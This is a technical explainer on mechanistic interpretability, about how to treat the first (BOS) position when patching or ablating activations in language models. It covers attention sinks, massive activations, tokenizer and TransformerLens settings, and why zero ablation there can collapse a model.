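# Treating the Beginning-of-Sequence Position in Activation Patching and Ablation

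## What is unusual about the first position, and what ablation does

Activation patching and ablation are methods for working out what the parts of a language model do. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. An experimenter runs the model on some text, overwrites some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), and checks how the prediction changes. If overwriting a component's output ruins an answer, that component probably mattered to it. In both methods, the experimenter must choose what to write in place of the original activations.

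That choice needs particular care at the first position of the input. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, and the activations at that position are often unlike those at any other. This is because of how the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, moves information between positions.

### How a transformer treats its first position

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. From then on every position carries its own running vector, the residual stream. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works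 on each position separately. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output back. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

h_new = h + F(norm(h))

where h is the residual stream at one position and F is the block. Since blocks only ever add, a large number that an early block writes stays in the stream until a later block writes its opposite.

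The normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length before it enters the block. In the common version, norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. The block therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but not its magnitude. If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, dividing by the length shrinks all the others to almost nothing.

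Attention blocks consist of many heads working in parallel. At each position a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It scores position j for position i by comparing the query at i with the key at j, and a function called the softmax converts the scores s into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summing over all k ≤ i

The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head must distribute its full weight across the tokens even when none of them is relevant. The sum stops at position i. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using the tokens it has to predict.

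For the first position, the sum has a single term, so its attention weight on itself is exactly one in every head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the whole attention block then reduces to one fixed linear map. Later text cannot change any activation at the first position, so if the same token always stands there, its activations are the same on every prompt. The first position is also the only one that every position can attend to.

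### BOS tokens, attention sinks and massive activations

The BOS token is a fixed special token that many tokenizers put in front of the text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that LLaMA and Mistral models use one, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. A model without a BOS token still has a first position, filled by some other token, and usually still treats that position oddly.

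The first oddity is the attention sink, a position that receives much of the attention of many heads regardless of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to run models on endless streams of text. To save memory, they kept only the most recent tokens, but the model broke down once the first few had dropped out. Putting four initial tokens back fixed it. To test whether the meaning of those tokens mattered, they replaced the four with line breaks, and Llama-2-13B predicted text nearly as well. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 5.60 with the line breaks and 5.40 with the original tokens (lower is better), so position evidently mattered more than content.

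Sinks can be very strong. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token on a typical prompt. Another common measure is the share of heads that have a sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first position receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average, and by that standard 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have one. They concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the choice makes a large difference. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in only 46% of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

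The second oddity is in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few coordinates far larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They describe this criterion as loose, but it is now the usual one. In LLaMA2-7B the largest activation reached 2,622 against a median of 0.2, a ratio of about 13,000. On a short input, at most four of some 40,000 activations in a layer qualified. The fifth largest, at 156.9, exceeded 100 but was only about 785 times the median.

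Massive activations occur in the same few coordinates on every input. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first position. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B has them at further punctuation and at words that carry little meaning, such as "of". They appear abruptly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and fade near the end.

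Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how this happens. The fixed linear map at the first position pushes almost any token's vector toward one direction, and an early MLP block greatly amplifies vectors pointing that way. A late block then cancels the resulting spike by writing values of the opposite sign. When they tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, more than 98% produced massive activations in all seven models tested, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

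Normalization connects the two oddities. In LLaMA2-13B, the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates. At the first position, two of them average about −1,278 and −788, while the median magnitude is about 0.4. After normalization, the two large ones are near −61 and −38, and a typical small one is near 0.02. The next block therefore receives, in effect, a constant vector with two non-zero entries and almost no trace of the original token. The keys that heads compute from it are nearly constant too, and any head whose queries point toward that key will have a sink. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the key at the first position is shorter than other keys, so the high scores come from the small angle between it and the queries.

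Massive activations and attention sinks do not always occur together, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied where they applied normalization. One variant cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 46% to 42%. An experimenter who finds no massive activations therefore cannot conclude that there is no sink.

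### Why sinks form

Researchers have proposed several functions for the sink, and they don't all mean the same thing by "function". Xiao and colleagues think it absorbs unused attention. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, and heads put the excess on the initial tokens because all later positions can attend to them. Gu and colleagues hold a version of this view, in which the first key stores surplus attention while its small value vector adds little to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue instead that the sink supplies a constant bias, like the b in y = Wx + b. They split each head's output into the part from positions with massive activations and the part from all other positions, and found the first part almost identical across positions and inputs. Barbero and colleagues think the sink limits mixing between positions. Attention averages information across positions,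 and many layers of averaging would make the vectors at different positions too alike to be useful, so heads that mostly attend to the first position slow the process down. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best"), the effect spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the BOS token.

These accounts overlap, since sinks can limit mixing between tokens only because idle heads can put their attention on the first position. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, accordingly assigns them to different levels of explanation, with the softmax constraint as the mathematical origin of sinks and the constant bias as their function. But two disagreements do affect experiments.

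It is unclear whether the value at the sink contributes anything. If heads attend to the sink only when they have nothing to add, its value should be close to zero. But if the sink acts as a bias, later layers may depend on what it adds. Training experiments support both views. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a learned gate that could switch it off, the share of heads with sinks dropped from 46% to 6% and perplexity stayed at 10.1, as expected if sinks had been acting as gates. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the attention blocks explicit bias terms to learn, massive activations no longer formed. Both kinds of sink may well exist. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both within individual vision transformers, where some heads had near-zero values at the sink and others sent the same sizeable vector to every position. Because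 these are image models whose attention has no causal mask, the finding does not show how common each kind is in language models.

The other disagreement is over whether training on longer contexts produces stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues predicted that it would, because there is more to mix, and results from small models of about 120 million parameters supported this. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in their larger models the sink rate hardly changed as the maximum length grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and that it dropped from 46% to 13% when they left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head concentrate on nearby tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), a causal study, found that each component that produces the sink in GPT-2 is absent from some other model that has a sink anyway. An explanation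 that holds in one model may therefore fail in another, and an attention map alone will not show which explanation applies. The size of the value vector at the first position is easy to measure and more informative.

### Patching, ablation and circuits

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which parts of the model retrieve the city with activation patching, an experimenter needs a second prompt that differs in the relevant respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. The usual measurement is the change in the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris". Repeating this for each layer, head and position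 shows where the landmark makes a difference.

Ablation overwrites an activation to remove its contribution, and its variants differ only in what they replace it with. Here is what each variant would do to the output of one MLP block at the word "Colosseum", with denoising, the opposite procedure, included for comparison.

| Procedure | Prompt the model runs on | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|---|
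| Zero ablation | The Colosseum is in | Zeros |
| Mean ablation | The Colosseum is in | The average at that position over a set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | The Colosseum is in | The activation from "The Louvre is in" |
| Denoising | The Louvre is in | The activation from "The Colosseum is in" |

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning to the model. They generally prefer activations from a second prompt to either. These tend to keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions, and a well-chosen pair of prompts isolates one property. For example, patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre identifies components that handle the landmark, but not those that only encode that the answer should be a place, because those do the same thing on both prompts. Zeroing could disrupt either kind.

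Resample ablation is a form of noising, which replaces activations in a clean run with ones from a corrupted run to test whether they are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising replaces activations in a corrupted run with clean ones to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results on the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented mechanism for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. When the corrupted prompt is two random words, denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

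The head and the neuron together form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, or how much of the full model's performance survives. Automated discovery methods rely on many such ablations. Unless the experimenter makes an exception, these ablations include activations at the first position, even though those activations may have no particular connection with the task.

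The effect of ablating the first position depends heavily on the replacement values. In LLaMA2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote just two numbers, the massive activations at the first position, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average values left it at 4.88.

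## Checking what occupies the first position before intervening

The first position may hold a BOS token, the first word of a sentence or padding, depending on the tokenizer, the software and the prompts. A mistake about which one it holds often leaves the model's output looking normal. Before intervening, it helps to check whether there is a BOS token, whether the opening tokens vary between prompts, where the massive activations are, and how much attention the first position receives.

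### BOS tokens in the tokenizer and the library

A BOS token may come from the tokenizer, the interpretability software or the prompt text. TransformerLens, a library for reading and overwriting a model's activations, has a setting called prepend_bos that puts a BOS token in front of a text prompt. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* turns it on for GPT-2, although GPT-2 was not trained with one. The demo reports that the extra token often makes the model's behaviour more stable, because GPT-2 treats the first token oddly. One of the demo's prompts is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Without a BOS token, the first token would be "When", so GPT-2 would treat part of the sentence oddly.

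According to comments in the library's source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026), TransformerLens adds a BOS token to text prompts by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. The same prompt may therefore be one token longer in TransformerLens than in other software. If an experimenter passes in token IDs instead of text, TransformerLens uses exactly those tokens, whether or not they include a BOS token.

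The extra token also shifts every later position by one. Counting from zero, the second "John" in the prompt above is at position 10 with a BOS token and at position 9 without. If an experimenter looks up the position in text tokenized without a BOS token and then patches a run that has one, the patch overwrites the activation at the comma. The simplest safeguard is to print the tokens that enter the model.

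It can be harder to find out whether a model was trained with a BOS token. The tokenizer's settings are a clue. TransformerLens, for example, loads the tokenizers of OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi models with automatic BOS tokens switched off. If the documentation is unclear, the experimenter can measure how well the model predicts ordinary text with and without the token.

### Opening tokens that never change

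The first token is the same in every prompt if there is a BOS token, but may vary otherwise. In the demo, for example, six of the eight prompts begin with "When" and two with "After". To check, an experimenter can line up the tokenized prompts and find the first position where they differ. Because of the causal mask, activations at all earlier positions are identical across prompts, so mean and resample ablation there change nothing.

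This constant stretch can be much longer than one token. Prompts for chat models follow a template, a fixed text that marks who is speaking and often includes standing instructions. All the prompts in an experiment may share the template's opening tokens, which makes the location of the sink less certain. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with a fixed token at the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same for a fixed token near the start, but when that token was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token became the sink again.

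Released chat models probably keep their sink at the first position, because they usually learn the template only after most of their training. Gu and colleagues found almost the same number of heads with sinks at the first position in the chat and base versions of LLaMA3-8B. In Mistral-7B, the share of such heads was 88% in the chat version and 97% in the base version. Measuring every position in the template, not only the first, would show where a particular model has its sink.

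### Where the massive activations are

The experimenter locates massive activations by recording the largest magnitude in the residual stream at each layer and position, comparing it with the median for that layer, and applying the usual criterion. The test should include the prompts from the planned experiment, because the positions of massive activations depend on the text in many models.

The layer where massive activations first appear is also worth recording, because overwriting the residual stream before that layer changes the input to the block that creates them, while overwriting it afterwards replaces the activations themselves. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that they first appear in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traces them to an MLP in layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.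 In Phi-2 and OPT, the starting point is less clear because the values build up gradually over many layers.

Some models depart further from the usual pattern. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, they found massive activations at the start, at punctuation, and at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". The Gemma 3 values can also exceed float16's maximum of about 65,500 and become infinity, so the Gemma 3 models need a format with a wider range.

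Checking only one early layer can miss sinks that form later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that arise in the middle layers of models from 11 families, where particular MLPs push the vectors of other tokens toward the direction of the main sink. These secondary sinks appear at about the depth where the main sink weakens. They receive less attention than the main sink and last for a varying number of layers.

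### Measuring attention with the sink score

Massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately, so attention needs its own measurement. The standard one is the sink score of Gu and colleagues, which is the share of heads that have a sink by their definition. For a prompt of T tokens, numbered from 0 to T − 1, they first average the attention that a head gives to the first position:

a = (1/T) · Σ weight(i, 0), summing over i = 0, …, T − 1

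A head has a sink if a exceeds the threshold, usually 0.3. The same formula works for any other position k if the average covers only positions from k onward, since earlier positions cannot attend to k.

As an example, take a model with three heads and a prompt of four tokens.

| Head | Attention to the first position from positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Sink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
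| B | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | Yes |
| C | 1, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.28 | No |

Two of the three heads qualify, so the sink score is 67%. But head B spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, and it qualifies because the prompt is so short. The first position always gives itself a weight of one, and the next few positions have few other tokens to attend to. On a 64-token prompt, the same even spread would give the first position an average weight of only 0.07.

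By this definition, a head with perfectly even attention counts as having a sink on any prompt of up to nine tokens. At 15 tokens, the length of the "John and Mary" prompt, its average attention to the first position is still 0.22. Circuit experiments often use prompts about this short, so their sink scores are not comparable with published ones. Gu and colleagues fix the length at 64 tokens for this reason. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* instead averages only over the attention from the second half of the prompt.

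A single score for the whole model also hides differences between layers, so it helps to compute the score separately for each layer. Some recent models need a further check because they have a built-in sink, a learned number in each head that competes with the real tokens in the softmax. In such a model, a head that gives little attention to the first position may be giving the rest to the built-in sink rather than to the text. Even with a built-in sink, the first token can remain the main sink in some heads, as *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports from MiniMax's trial of this design.

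### What happens without the BOS token

Leaving out the BOS token hardly affects some models and severely degrades others. Barbero and colleagues studied this by training 120-million-parameter models that differed in where the BOS token appeared during training. Peng and colleagues removed the token from released models. The table gives the models' sink scores and losses. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so lower is better.

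| Model | Sink score with BOS | Sink score without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained without BOS | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Small model, BOS before each document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Small model, BOS always at the first position | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
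| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

The first three rows use texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens and the others use texts of at most 64, so scores are comparable within each group but not between them.

Among the small models, only the one that always had a BOS token at the first position in training breaks down. Its loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with about 15 before. This is probably because developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so many sequences start in the middle of a document. A model trained on these has to form its sink on whatever token comes first. If every sequence starts with a BOS token, the model never has to form its sink on any other token.

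The Llama models resemble the small model that had a BOS token before each document. Peng and colleagues computed the sink score starting from successively later layers and found that removing the BOS token mainly affects the first two layers. From the third layer on, the score in Llama-3.1-8B is 95.4% with or without the token. When the token is removed, the model has rebuilt the sink on the first ordinary word by that layer.

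In these models, both the BOS token and the first position can produce a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated the two effects by swapping the BOS token with the 16th token of the text. After the swap, 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink at the first position and 76% had one at the BOS token (a head can have both). In Mistral-7B-v0.3, 17% had a sink at the first position and 64% had one at the BOS token, so the token matters more than the position in that model.

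Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. They argue that Mistral never learned to form a sink from position alone because later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one. Two results count against this explanation. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows, a sink still formed on the first token of the text. And the small model that always had BOS at the first position lost its sink even though it had no sliding window. A BOS token at the start of every training sequence would also explain Mistral's behavior, but none of these studies documents how Mistral's developers arranged the training text.

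Mistral's loss does not rise when the BOS token is missing, probably because the sink moves elsewhere. Oh and colleagues found that without a BOS token, Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop and none at the first position. Adding a BOS token at the start moved them there. When the BOS token came after the full stop instead, both tokens had massive activations. An experimenter who ablates the first position of Mistral-7B without a BOS token may therefore find no effect, because the sink is several words later.

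Omitting the BOS token harms Gemma models much more. Owen and colleagues found that it raised the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B on Wikipedia text from 6.4 to 123, and that of Gemma-7B from 6.4 to about 311 million, which is worse than guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. The massive activations disappeared in both models. In the Gemma 3 family they only shrank, and perplexity rose less, from 5.5 to 14.4 for Gemma-3-12B.

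Barbero and colleagues offer a Gemma 7B experiment as evidence that sinks limit mixing. In the experiment, a one-word change spreads more widely when the BOS token is removed. But the model can barely predict text without that token, so the wider spread may come partly from the general breakdown, which weakens the evidence.

Even in models that perform well without the BOS token, omitting it may do more harm on short prompts. Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.07 for Llama-3.2-1B on texts of 4,096 tokens, both with and without the token. On the short texts of Peng and colleagues, omitting it raised the model's loss by 0.10, which increases perplexity by about 10%. The two tests used different texts, but together they suggest that the damage is concentrated in the first few dozen tokens, where most circuit experiments take place.

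### Padding and repeated tokens

All the prompts in a batch must have the same length. One solution is left padding, which adds filler tokens in front of the shorter prompts. Position zero then holds padding in some prompts and the real first token in others. An intervention there would overwrite the attention sink in the longest prompts and an irrelevant filler token in the rest, so the average effect would look weak.

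In a shorter prompt, the sink most likely moves to the first real token, because the software hides the padding from attention and that token can attend only to itself, like a token at position zero. Kiya and colleagues created the same condition by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the share of heads with a sink at that token from 0.1% to 74%.

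GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector, and its attention sink depends on the vector for the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that replacing this vector with the one for the second position cut the average attention to the first position from 0.56 to 0.02, while zeroing the token's own vector left it at 0.56. Software that pads on the left must renumber the positions so that the first real token still receives the first position vector. TransformerLens does this automatically, but the experimenter must still count positions from the first real token when choosing where to intervene.

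A doubled BOS token is harder to notice. This can happen when a chat template already contains a BOS token and the tokenizer adds another. Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS token raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B only from 2.66 to 2.68, so the model seems to work normally even though it now has two sinks. Llama models and most other recent ones use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys and add nothing to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues proved that in such models, identical tokens at the start of a prompt have identical residual streams in every layer. Both BOS tokens therefore carry the same massive activations and share the attention between them. Ablating the first would leave an intact copy at the next position, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the sink does not matter.

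The same proof explains what happens when a prompt is one token repeated. Gu and colleagues found that the sink score at the first position fell to zero in LLaMA and Mistral models, because every position, not just the first, had massive activations. In GPT2-XL, whose position vectors still distinguish the repeated tokens, the score remained at 62%.

Repetition later in a prompt can have a similar effect. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied why models asked to repeat a word many times eventually produce unrelated text. They found that the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later MLP then make the marked token's residual stream very large. The mark depends on the token attending only to itself. In a long run of identical tokens, each one attends mostly to copies of itself,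 which gives almost the same result, so the layer marks these tokens too.

Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 a BOS token and a short phrase followed by 500 copies of one word. As the word repeated, the output of the first attention layer approached its output for that word alone at the first position. The repeated words then attracted about as much attention as a normal first token. Setting the responsible neurons to zero greatly reduced the size of the residual stream at both the BOS token and the repeated words, which indicates that the same mechanism acts at both. Runs of similar but not identical tokens can also trigger this mechanism.

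Filler text can create attention sinks. TransformerLens' demo suggests adding words or line breaks at the start of shorter prompts to make all prompts equally long. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break carries massive activations, so an added line break would carry them instead of the sentence's own punctuation. Choosing prompts that already have the same number of tokens avoids the problem.

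## Replacing the first position with zeros, and why the model can collapse

Zero is the simplest replacement value. At most positions, zeroing an activation removes little more than the information it carried. At the first position, it can also destroy the attention sink. Some models then lose the ability to predict any text, while others hardly change. The outcome also depends on what the experimenter zeroes, since "zeroing the first position" can mean at least four different interventions.

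### Why a zero vector stays zero

Suppose an experimenter sets the entire residual stream at the first position to zero at some layer of a LLaMA model. The next block starts by normalizing it. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, whose full formula is

norm(h) = w · h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

where w is a learned scale for each coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When every coordinate of h is zero, so is every coordinate of the result.

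Each head multiplies this result by three weight matrices to get the query, key and value, which are all zero because any matrix times a zero vector gives zero. Rotary position embeddings make no difference, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. The first position attends only to itself, so its attention output comes entirely from its own value and is also zero. The MLP then receives a zero vector and outputs a zero vector. Neither block adds anything, so the next layer also starts from zero.

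Once the residual stream at the first position is zero, it therefore stays zero through all the remaining layers. This holds for any pre-norm model (one that normalizes the input to each block) without biases, the constants that some models add after a normalization or a matrix multiplication. Zeroing the position before the MLP that creates the massive activations doesn't help, because that MLP then has nothing to amplify. Leaving the BOS token out of the text is different, because many models can then rebuild the sink on the token that takes its place.

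In a model with biases, a zeroed first position does not stay zero. GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned bias after rescaling, and its attention and MLP blocks also have biases. The zero vector therefore becomes non-zero at the first normalization, and both blocks then add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5, RMSNorm still returns zero, but the queries, keys and values have biases. The key at the first position becomes the key bias, and the value bias passes through the attention block into the residual stream. Even if the resulting vector is short, the next normalization scales it up to the standard length before it reaches the following block.

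In such models the first position ends up with a fixed vector that depends only on the weights and biases. That vector may not act as an attention sink. GPT-2's sink depends on the position vector that the model adds at the input, and zeroing the residual stream there removes that vector. An experimenter can check a particular model by printing the norm of the residual stream at the first position after each layer.

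### What a zero key does to attention

A head scores a position by taking the dot product of a query with that position's key. If the key is zero, the score is zero for every query.

If a head gives the first position a score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0, the first position receives 403/(403 + 20) of the attention, or 95%, since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1. Zeroing the first position's key makes its score 0 as well, so all 21 scores are equal and it receives 1/21, or 5%.

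| | Score of the first position | Weight on the first position | Weight on each other token | Weight on all 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before zeroing | 6 | 95.3% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| After zeroing | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

The weight on every other token, and so its contribution to the head's output, rises about twentyfold. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The same happens at every later position and in every head that relied on the sink. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these distorted vectors, so the errors can grow with depth.

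The size of the jump is easy to estimate from an attention map. If a head puts a fraction a of its attention on the sink, and zeroing removes most of it, the weight on the other tokens rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − a). The factor is 2 for a = 0.5, 5 for a = 0.8 and 20 for a = 0.95. The change is therefore largest in heads that put nearly all their attention on the sink and so contributed little before zeroing.

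However, this estimate can be too pessimistic. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but zeroing the key sets the sink's score to 0 regardless of the other scores. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that after massive activations appear, the scores of sinks tend to be slightly positive and those of other tokens negative. If the sink scores 1 and each of the 20 other tokens scores −5, the sink again receives 95% of the attention. Zeroing its key lowers its score only from 1 to 0, so it keeps 88% of the attention, and the weight on the other tokens rises by a factor of 2.5. Two heads with identical attention maps can therefore react very differently to zeroing, and the experimenter has to look at the scores before the softmax to tell them apart.

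Zeroing the residual stream at the first position also zeroes its value vector, so the head loses whatever constant vector the sink was supplying. Zeroing the value vector alone would cause only this loss, because the attention weights in that layer don't depend on it.

When both the key and the value are zero, all that remains of the first position is a 1 in the denominator of the softmax:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (1 + Σ exp(s(i, k))), summing over k = 1, …, i

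This is the same formula as "SoftMax-off-by-one", a proposed replacement for softmax that lets a head give almost no weight to any real token. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with it. On long text, with the first four tokens kept in memory, its perplexity was 18.01, against 18.05 for an ordinary model. A zero key and value are therefore harmless if the model has them throughout training, but zero ablation introduces them into a model that was trained with a different sink.

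Even the model trained with this formula depended on its real initial tokens. When the researchers dropped those tokens from memory, its perplexity rose to 29,214, although the denominator still included the extra 1.

### Four ways to zero the first position

The four interventions differ in what they leave behind and in whether later layers can repair the damage.

| What the experimenter zeroes | What remains at the first position | Key in later layers | Can later layers restore the sink? |
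|---|---|---|---|
| The massive coordinates | All the other coordinates | Non-zero, but in a different direction | Only if they write massive activations too |
| The output of the MLP that writes them | Whatever the other blocks wrote | Similar to an ordinary token's key | Only if they write massive activations too |
| The whole residual vector | Nothing | Exactly zero | Not in a model without biases |
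| The stored key and value in one layer | The whole residual stream | Unchanged | They still have it |

**The whole residual vector.** Other positions receive information from the first position only through its keys and values. In a model without biases, zeroing the first position's residual vector therefore has the same effect on them as zeroing its input to every later attention block. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) zeroed these attention inputs in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where its massive activations emerge. The average score on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 37.9. On PIQA, which offers two answers per question, the score fell from 80.3 to 49.4, no better than guessing.

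Fine-tuning the model with the zeros in place recovered most of this loss, bringing the average to 62.2. The original weights therefore depended on the sink, but answering the questions did not require anything stored at the first position.

The effect of zeroing seems to depend heavily on how many layers it reaches. For mathematics benchmarks, the researchers zeroed the attention input in only one layer, the first with massive activations. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 20.9 with the zeros and 20.3 without. On Math500, which has harder problems, it fell from 43.0 to 38.3. The other test used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the mechanism. Zeroing the attention input in one layer leaves the sink in all later layers, whereas zeroing the residual stream removes it from them all.

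In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first-layer MLP's contribution to the BOS token's residual stream in LLaMA3-8B, but kept the attention block's contribution. The share of heads with a sink at the BOS token, normally 85% to 100%, dropped to zero and stayed there in all later layers. The BOS vector remained within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length.

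Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat this MLP as the source of the massive activations, but Oh and colleagues traced them to the MLP one layer later. Both could be right if the first MLP prepares the vector that the second amplifies. That would match the mechanism Peng and colleagues describe, in which two layers together identify the first position and enlarge its vector. Removing an MLP's output can thus destroy a sink even if that MLP does not write the large values itself.

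The result also varies between models. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and removing a single stage has only a partial effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that in some models the sink remained after the massive activations were gone.

Oh and colleagues intervened on the weights instead. In the MLP that writes the massive activations, they zeroed the input weights of the five neurons with the largest activations. This changes about 0.0005% of the parameters in Llama-3-8B, yet perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 105. In Llama-3-70B it rose from 2.68 to 11,136. When they kept the five neurons in Llama-3-8B and zeroed the input weights of all the others in that MLP, perplexity rose only to 10.2.

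Changing the weights silences the neurons at every position, so this test does not isolate the effect of the first position. But routine experiments that zero-ablate each MLP in turn across the whole prompt do the same thing. In a Llama model, an early MLP is likely to look essential for any task, and only a further test can show whether the task itself depends on that MLP.

While generating text, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. An experimenter can zero the first position's cache entry or delete it. Deletion is harsher because it removes the position from the softmax, so all of its attention weight goes to the other tokens. This happens even in heads where a zeroed key, which gives a score of zero, would have kept most of the attention on the first position.

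Xiao and colleagues found the attention sink through a deletion of this kind, in all layers at once. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. Restoring the first four tokens reduced it by a factor of nearly a thousand. They attribute the collapse to losing the largest term in the softmax's denominator, as in the worked example above.

Removing the initial tokens raised perplexity far less in other models than in Llama-2-7B. It rose from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B and from 12.1 to 21.6 in Pythia-12B, but from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

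Xiao and colleagues found that recomputing everything from the latest tokens also prevented the collapse, but was much slower. The oldest of these tokens is then in the first position and can become a new sink. The models evidently needed a sink, though not necessarily the original one.

### Zeroing only the massive activations

Most published evidence on zeroing comes from the narrowest intervention, which sets a few massive coordinates to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Without the massive coordinates, normalization no longer shrinks the ordinary ones to almost nothing. They now make up the entire vector, so the key is not zero, and the next block receives a direction it would normally never receive from the sink.

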